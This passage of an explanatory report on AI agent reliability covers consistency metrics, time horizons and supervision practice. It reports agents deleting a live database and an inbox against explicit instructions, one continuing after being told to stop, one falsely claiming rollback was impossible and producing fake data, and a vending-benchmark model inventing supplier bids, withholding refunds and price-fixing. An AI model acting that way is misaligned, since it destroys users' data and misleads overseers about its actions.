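| Perfect selection | 86 | 36 |

The first and third methods used the same model, so the executed checks probably explain much of the six-task difference. However, a task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked runs passed, which favours a method that leaves several runs tied. Some of the remaining errors came from the checks. In two tasks the system rejected the only good run because it applied an instruction too literally, and in two others it couldn't run the software that the decisive checks needed.

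Sun and colleagues' system also found a fault in a program that had passed the benchmark's tests. The program had to calculate a property of small matrices (tables of numbers) faster than a standard library. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The system tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of extremely different magnitudes, for which the program's result didn't meet the condition stated in the task.

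An agent that received the results of these checks while it was working solved 73 of 87 tasks, compared with 63 without them, but took about ten times as long. The researchers didn't give the unaided agent the same extra time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the checks.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

When no outside check exists, a user may take agreement between several runs as a sign that the answer is right. Mehta tested this with 8,000 runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions required facts from more than one document, and the models could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

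| Model | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% |

Some of the difference may reflect easier questions, as with Yagubyan's office tasks. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

On the 36 hardest questions, the models answered consistently in 61 model-question pairs, and the scoring marked 52 of these wrong. Mehta estimates that about 30 percent of the 52 were acceptable answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 real errors, so about 60 percent of the consistent answers were wrong. A high error rate is expected here, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the four models together usually got wrong. Under a more lenient scoring rule,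 consistent answers to these questions were still correct more often than inconsistent ones.

Agreement on the final answer was more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for improving them. When all three runs agreed, GPT-5's answer was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a single run. The runs agreed on 55 percent of the questions. Out of 100 questions, a person who checked only the other 45 would find about 13 of the 20 errors and miss about 7. Requiring five matching answers raised accuracy to 90 percent, but only 48 percent of questions qualified. Claude and Llama showed similar gains, but Gemini's unanimous answers were right only 73 percent of the time, barely more than its single runs.

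The models' stated confidence was a worse guide to failure than disagreement between runs. Mehta measured how often a randomly chosen failure looked more doubtful than a randomly chosen success, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. For GPT-5, the figure was 73 percent using disagreement and 55 percent using stated confidence. Disagreement was also the better sign for Claude and Llama.

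Agreement between runs mainly shows how strongly a model favours one answer, and a few runs are not enough to establish even that. An answer with a probability of only 50 percent will appear three times in a row one time in eight. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one 45 percent, three matching answers are more likely to be wrong than right (0.45³ is about 0.09 and 0.4³ about 0.06). Mehta found that 61 percent of Claude's errors were on questions where its actions were consistent, compared with 25 percent of Llama's, so repetition would give less warning of mistakes by Claude, the more accurate model.

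A second model can help, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini models were each over 90 percent accurate on stock-market prices, but were wrong together more than twice as often as expected by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of five agents that all use the same nonexistent command option and would outvote a correct but less familiar alternative.

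When the refund assistant's runs disagree on a claim, that is a good reason to send it to the manager. Unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that the approval is correct, because an outdated note would cause the same error in every run, and probably in a different model as well. Comparing the note with the manager's current policy would reveal the error after a single run.

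## How consistently do agents complete the same task?

If the refund assistant pays customers directly, each payment depends on a single run, and the shop can't choose among several drafts. An average success rate doesn't show how much the runs differ, so researchers give agents the same task several times and compare the results.

### Two agents with the same average

Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

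pass^k = p^k

Benchmarks often run each task exactly *k* times and report the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits this measure to the 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that introduced τ-bench, a test of customer service agents.

A second measure, outcome consistency, ignores whether the agent is right and looks only at whether its results agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as:

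outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, the variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives (2p − 1)². On this measure, an agent that handles a claim correctly in three of five runs scores only 0.04.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of their runs. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task.

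| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 0.80 | Almost 1 |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent A is easier to work with. If it always fails on claims that involve two currencies, the shop can find this out and send those claims to a person. Agent B could fail on any claim. But several attempts and a reliable check would help B more, because it can do every task.

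An agent that fails every task every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

Measuring only a few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If researchers estimate *p* from *K* runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, agent B would on average score about 0.49, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2, even though its true consistency is zero.

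### Two years of models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. They also did 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The other 24 were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times.

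Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably beat older ones on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, their compute use also varied a lot between runs of the same task.

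The overall reliability score is an average of three parts:

- consistency, which covers results, actions and resource use in equal shares
- robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results

Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total, and the parts did not all change in the same way. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but several did much worse when the researchers reworded the same instruction.

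The researchers scored rule violations separately because averaging could hide a rare but severe failure. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness could produce a different pattern. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the result. GAIA agents also browse the live web, so some of the variation between runs may come from the pages they find.

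The sampling settings may matter most for the comparison over time. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models, which are more common among the newer releases, don't let users change it and so ran at their default settings. If those defaults include random sampling, they added variation to the newer models' results that the older models' results didn't have, which could hide some of the progress.

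### How accuracy limits consistency

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from always right.

If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. Consistency is therefore at least 0.96 at an average of 99 percent, and at least 0.81 at 95 percent. At 80 percent it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, and at 50 percent anywhere from 0 to 1.

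The limit is symmetrical around a 50 percent success rate. An agent that improves from 20 to 50 percent can therefore become less consistent, because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to always fail. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

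### Whether stronger models repeat their successes

More encouragingly, Bi and colleagues found that mixed results fell from 32–36 percent of cases with GPT-6 Luna to 7–8 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol. Higher accuracy explains some of the drop. If every case had the same success rate *p*, the expected share of mixed results over three runs would be 3p(1 − p), which is the highest possible for that average success rate. This maximum is 64 percent for Luna, which was right about 69 percent of the time, and 34 to 40 percent for Sol, which was right 84 to 87 percent of the time.

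Luna's mixed results were thus about half the maximum, and Sol's about a fifth. Sol was more consistent than its higher accuracy alone would require. But this compares only two models on one kind of task, so it doesn't show that consistency rises with every new release.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit, such as restarting an engine in flight. Each model did 73 tasks, based on the official handbooks of two light aircraft, three times each. The simulator always responds to the same commands in the same way, so differences between runs came from the model. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 percent), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

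The published rates also limit how many tasks each model could have completed in some runs but not others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 159 of its 219 runs. It succeeded all three times on 39 tasks, which accounts for 117 of those successes. The other 42 came from the remaining 34 tasks, with at most two successes per task, so between 21 and 34 tasks had mixed results. The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for four other models.

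| Model | Success rate | All three runs succeed (pass^3) | Tasks with mixed results, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 21–34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 19–37 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 9–18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 13–26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 28–55 |

Qwen3.7-Max succeeded less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but had fewer mixed tasks. Sol's lead of 14 points in average success shrinks to 3 points when all three runs have to succeed. GLM-5.2 had more mixed tasks than its predecessor, GLM-5.1, and half the pass^3, so upgrading to a newer version does not always improve consistency.

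Many of the mixed results came from skipped steps. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had taken that step in either of its other two runs. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of these cases, so they were often able to do the steps they skipped.

The scoring was strict, which makes mixed results more likely. A run failed if a single switch ended in the wrong position, and two-thirds of the failed runs had achieved all the critical goals. The models also had to rely on their own knowledge, because the test gave them no emergency checklist. An agent with the checklist in its context might skip fewer steps.

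### Failures that repeat

Other failures are the same in every run. Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs by four of the models and separated mistakes for which the model had given a reason from those with no visible reason. From the weakest model to the strongest, mistakes with no visible reason fell from 526 to 114, while mistakes with a reason stayed between 117 and 164. In one mistake with a reason, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left a standby battery off after an electrical fire because it treated this as part of the fire procedure, but the handbook required the battery to be on.

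Several models shared some of the same plausible but wrong reasons, mostly in four kinds of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 40 percent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 percent on a set of tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models. Greater ability seems to reduce careless omissions faster than errors caused by wrong reasoning.

A low score for repeated success can also mean that the tasks are hard. In Gou, Yang and colleagues' *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment with a hidden circuit through its pins and then build a working copy. Each agent had two trials per task without a description of the circuit and two with one. Without a description, GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on 5 of the 18 tasks (27.8 percent). It passed 12 of 36 trials overall, so it must have passed one trial on 2 tasks and none on 11. If it had had a one-in-three chance on every task,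 about 8 tasks would have had mixed results. Astra was therefore fairly consistent, mostly because it failed both trials on most tasks. With a description, it passed both trials on 7 tasks, one on 2 and none on 9.

Astra's four attempts at an Ethernet circuit, two in each setting, were all more than 99 percent correct by the benchmark's partial score. All four failed the same two test cases, which Claude Opus 5.5 passed in all four of its attempts. In one run, 26 of Astra's own experiments had found no error. More experiments of the same kind would have made the circuit look better tested without triggering the faulty behaviour.

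Peng and colleagues found that agents repeatedly made the wrong decision after a check failed. Their 97 tasks come mainly from industrial quality control, where an agent might have to confirm that a measuring device is accurate before analysing its measurements. Across 13 models, agents completed between 23 and 37 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts, and between 10 and 29 percent all three times. The models took the right route at 92 percent of matched decisions where the check passed, but at only 19 percent of those where it failed. They often reported the failed check correctly and ran the analysis anyway.

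This scoring may overstate the harm, because it counts a forbidden calculation even if the final report ignores the result. Human experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that 47 percent of the decisions that should have been stopped or redirected led to a report that relied on invalid evidence.

Changing the instructions had a large effect on some models. After the researchers stated that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice at 79 percent of failed checks, up from 23 percent. But its accuracy on passed checks fell from 82 to 67 percent.

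These results suggest that more capable models are more consistent mainly when they already solve nearly all the tasks. Below that level, a better model may occasionally solve tasks that a weaker one always fails, which makes its results less consistent. Individual models can also differ widely from this trend.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to a given level. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, which may be very different from the time the model takes.

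METR fits a curve to a model's average success on tasks of many lengths. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is 50 percent. It is 80 percent when (t/h)^b is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h / 4^(1/b).

In 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about 3 hours at 80 percent. These values give a *b* of about 0.83. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be a little over an hour at 90 percent and about four minutes at 99 percent, so the 16-hour figure is a poor guide to what the model can do nearly every time.

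The last two numbers are only illustrations, since the real curve is less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

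The longest horizons are also very uncertain. METR warns that measurements around 16 hours are noisy, according to the newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was.

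A horizon also doesn't measure consistency. A 50 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks could mean that the model solves the same half of them every time, like agent A, or that it solves each of them half the time, like agent B. Distinguishing the two requires running each task repeatedly and measuring its success rate.

Office work may be harder than the test tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks were all scored automatically and that few of them penalized mistakes, whereas an agent that pays refunds may be unable to correct one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of tasks that OpenAI's data shows models completing 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is a critic's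 reading of one company's figures, but the figures come from real work.

METR changed its tests in November 2026 in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker at the tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

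### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks may be harder simply because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the task needs 100 steps, the chance of completing it without an error is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete the same task 80 percent of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects them, and that any error makes the task fail.

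METR's figures don't fit a constant error rate well. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, its 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of its 50 percent horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). For a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, that would be about 5 hours, but METR's estimate is 3. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a constant rate, but the difference is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model may fail some short tasks because it lacks one piece of knowledge, and complete some long ones because each part is routine.

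Errors within a run often have a common cause, so they aren't independent. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an agent that reads a reworded question slightly differently may follow a different search strategy and carry the first misunderstanding through all the later steps. Suppose an agent gets an average of one step in a hundred wrong. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 37 percent of its 100-step tasks without an error. If they came in groups, with 10 wrong steps in every tenth run and none in the others, it would complete 90 percent without an error.

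The error rate can also rise during a task, for instance as outdated information builds up in the context. If it were 1 percent for the first 50 steps and 2 percent for the next 50, the chance of an error-free run would fall to 22 percent. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. In the one case that Bi and colleagues traced step by step, an agent searching a database wrote a faulty query at step 17, fixed it, and correctly identified the cause of the failure at step 31. If an agent made errors on 1 percent of steps and repaired 80 percent of those errors, 0.2 percent of steps would have a lasting error, and the agent would complete a 100-step task 82 percent of the time.

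An agent can correct an error only if it detects it in time. A faulty database query produces an error message, but a refund to the wrong customer may look like any other successful payment. In the cockpit test, the simulator carried out unsafe commands without alerting the model to the rule violation, which still counted if the model later restored the switch. Even a visible warning wasn't always enough. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max read an electrical fire warning and declared the task finished on its next turn.

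## What has happened when these systems worked with little supervision?

In real use, an agent can mistakenly delete a company's records or spend its money, and outsiders usually have to work out the cause from what the user posted afterwards. Two deletions, one in 2025 and one in 2026, became the standard examples, but only one is good evidence of a memory failure.

### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing in the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

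The AI Incident Database's page *SaaStr* adds that Lemkin had given the instruction repeatedly, and that the agent produced fake data and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The software blogger Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

The reports suggest that the agent had the instruction but didn't follow it. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces the post announcing the deletion, in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". Each time he repeated the instruction, he put it back into the context, so it is less likely that the agent had simply lost it. But only a log of what the model received just before the deletion could rule that out, and the reports are based on Lemkin's own posts.

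The agent's confession is weak evidence of what it had in its context when it deleted the data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission. But his question, quoted by Tom's Hardware, already mentioned both the deletion and the freeze, so the model could have written that reply from the question alone. Whatever was in the context, Lemkin's data would have been safer if the freeze had also removed the agent's permission to delete.

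The second case is from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails. In her explanation, which Willison quotes, she says that this request had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but that her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

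Yue's explanation fits the experiments in which agents broke rules that a summary had left out, and her rule was in the chat, where compaction does the most damage. But it is her own diagnosis, and CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, cautions that the product records it reviewed don't independently confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have made the agent more likely to act without asking.

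A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she had to run to the computer to stop it. The harness may have held her messages back until the current work was finished, which would be a fault in the software around the model, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots fit both explanations.

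Her trial on the toy inbox could not have revealed the problem if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. If an average email takes 300 tokens, a harness with a compaction threshold of 150,000 tokens will compact after about 500 emails. A trial with 100 emails would never reach that point, however many times she repeated it.

### Why incident reports can't give an error rate

Reports differ even on the outcome of Yue's case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete her emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", says that it deleted hundreds. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at a technology congress in March said it had deleted her entire inbox. All of these accounts go back to one person's posts, so they don't corroborate one another.

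Both deletions were also easy to notice, and both happened to people with a large audience. An agent running Google's Gemini similarly deleted a user's files, but Vanlightly came across that case only by chance. If the refund assistant approves a claim it should have refused, the customer has no reason to complain, and the shop may never find out. Agents that finish their work correctly don't appear in an incident database either. Ten reported deletions could come from a thousand runs or a hundred million, so the reports can show what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

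### Models running a shop

Trials give a better idea of frequency because the researchers count every run. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. It received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of external memory. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the same job for comparison.

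| Operator | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much as the person on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and tried to stock goods it didn't have. It also misread the rules, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business, when the condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It then declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

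Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, and they suggest that memory limits weren't the cause. Sonnet's worst run supports this, since it began with a wrong assumption about a delivery. But the result doesn't rule out memory problems, because the harness kept dropping old messages long after the window first filled. Sonnet also wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never read it back.

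Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the model lost money. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that sell online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

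One of its mistakes looks like forgetting. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic says that "learning and memory were substantial challenges" in this phase, but it also suspects that training to be helpful made the model give in too easily. Its account doesn't establish whether the model forgot its decision or remembered it but gave in to a customer.

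The model's notes for the shop also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. The entry followed an episode in which the model claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's December report on the second phase of its shop experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), shows much better results. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and the model had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these required procedures among its most effective changes. They put the relevant facts in the context when they were needed, so the model no longer had to look for them unprompted.

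A second agent, added as a manager, was less useful. It rejected more than 100 requests for generous treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

People still did much of the supervising. The shop's agent could not access a payment interface, so every purchase had to involve a person. Employees also stepped in when the agents were about to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and when the shopkeeper offered someone a security job for less than the minimum wage. Neither error involved lost information. When the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop in its own newsroom, the agent's purchases included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that this spending ruined the business. The reporters were trying to exploit the agent, so this trial is better evidence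 of how it handles pressure than of how it handles ordinary trading.

### Newer models make more money but break other rules

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 averaged a record 11,182 dollars in a version with competing shops. The figure isn't comparable with those from 2025 because the test has changed, and an average doesn't show how bad the worst run was. But a model that kept losing track of its orders would be unlikely to set such a record.

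Opus 5 made its money partly by inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The model's only stated goal was to make more money than its competitors, which explains these failures better than forgetting does. Not paying refunds left the bank balance higher, so an owner who checked only the balance would have mistaken this failure for success.

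The trend isn't the same for every release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models but behaved better. It still took part in price-fixing, though less than its predecessors, which had also used deception to win. A shop that chose its model by profit alone would therefore have rejected Opus 4.8 despite its better behavior.

### Office projects with thousands of files

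Unlike running a shop, which involves many small decisions, office work often ends in a single document that has to be right. AA-Briefcase tests models on such work with 91 tasks from four simulated multi-week projects. Specialists in fields such as data science and corporate strategy wrote the tasks. The model has to produce results such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). Some of the files contradict each other.

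In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 of them, no model passed more than half the checks. The 3 percent figure makes the work sound worse than it was. A model that passed each of ten independent checks 70 percent of the time would pass all ten only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Its drafts could save a colleague a lot of work, but they would usually need correcting before they went to a client.

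Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. The stronger models failed about 45 percent of the checks that needed no information beyond the prompt, and about 60 percent of those that needed five or more files. If the two kinds of check were otherwise equally hard, the extra files would account for about a quarter of the failures in the second group. Artificial Analysis found that stronger models most often failed by not meeting a requirement, including requirements stated in the task.

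The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can keep information over several weeks, which a real project would also require. Each task starts in a new run with the files supplied, and the model doesn't receive its own work from earlier weeks.

Newer models do better, but their published ratings can't be converted into the share of tasks they complete without a fault. On a December 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a rating of 1811, compared with 1669 for Claude Fable 5.1. These ratings combine Elo scores, which rank models against each other, with the results of the checks. On GDP.pdf, a different test of work with professional documents, Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31 percent of attempts, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

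### How much supervision agents get in practice

Companies that use agents have mostly limited how much the agents do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of those who answered the question, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own.

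Reliability was the main obstacle. When asked for their top development priority, 38 percent of respondents chose a category covering reliability, robustness and scalability, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. Teams told interviewers that they lacked good tests for their own tasks and that errors increased as tasks became more complex. A mistake by an agent that prepares insurance approvals, for instance, may not show up until a payment is lost or a patient's treatment is delayed. Some teams also kept old models running because a newer one had broken a working agent.

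The survey probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because it left out projects that companies had abandoned. Many respondents also came from the researchers' professional networks and AI events. The survey dates from 2025, so the step limits may have loosened since.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records up to early 2026. In Claude Code, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted. The longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily across model releases, so users' growing trust probably played a part.

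Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, twice the share among new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in, which requires someone to keep watching.

In a sample of 998,481 actions on Anthropic's service for developers, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 percent) than on the simplest ones (87 percent), although complex tasks offer more opportunities for error. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

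### Where agents have worked with less supervision

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, one let its agent explore freely. The agent maintained computer infrastructure and worked only in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where its mistakes could do no damage. Any change had to pass automatic checks before it reached the live system. Another team used an agent to investigate technical faults but gave it read-only access, so at worst it could produce a bad report, which an engineer could discard. Coding agents had an unusual advantage, because compiling a program and running its tests quickly reveals many mistakes.

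Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own programmers saw Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks double, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures come from Anthropic's report on its own product, and its staff know that product unusually well.

Converting a program from one framework to another suits a model working with little supervision because the old version shows what the new one should do. Android Developers, Google's site for app programmers, published results for such conversions in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 99 percent of the work on a habit-tracking app and 83 percent on a Bitcoin wallet, but all five runs on each app failed the tests. Across the benchmark's 30 tasks, it completed an average of 82 percent of the work but passed the tests in only 28 percent of runs. The average run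 took almost eight hours.

Because of the tests, nobody had to watch those eight hours of work to learn that the converted apps weren't ready. The tests could stop a nearly finished app from being released as finished, though they didn't make the agent better at the job. The refund assistant has no equivalent test of whether a customer was entitled to a payment.

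## How can one decide whether a task may run unsupervised?

The shop cannot automatically check whether a customer deserved a refund, but it could still let the assistant issue refunds unsupervised if errors were rare and cheap enough. Much of this depends on the task rather than the model, so the manager can assess that part before running any trials.

### Five questions about the task

One should first consider the harm an error could do, which may go beyond the money paid out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, for which a tribunal held the airline liable.

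Errors in the same task can also differ widely in how much harm they do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which software listened to medical appointments and drafted 7,545 notes. Physicians checked 356 of the notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Simply counting the errors would have given a misspelled street name the same weight as a missing allergy.

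Next, she should ask whether the shop can undo an error. It can move a misfiled email back, but it may never recover money sent to a stranger. Sometimes a small change, such as holding each refund for a day before paying it, makes an action reversible.

A delay helps only if someone notices the error in time. Since wrongful payments rarely bring complaints, the shop should check a random sample of finished cases instead of counting complaints.

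The fourth question is how much the task depends on earlier information. Translating a paragraph requires little beyond the paragraph. A refund depends on the current refund cap, the order and anything the shop has already promised, and each of these can be missing or out of date. The harness can reduce this risk by reading the cap from an official record every time.

Finally, she should ask which parts of the result a program can check. A program can confirm that the order exists, that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid and that nobody has refunded the order before, but it can't check whether the kettle arrived broken.

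| Question | Sorting emails by topic | Paying refunds | Deleting old customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A late reply | Up to several hundred dollars | Lost records, possibly a legal dispute |
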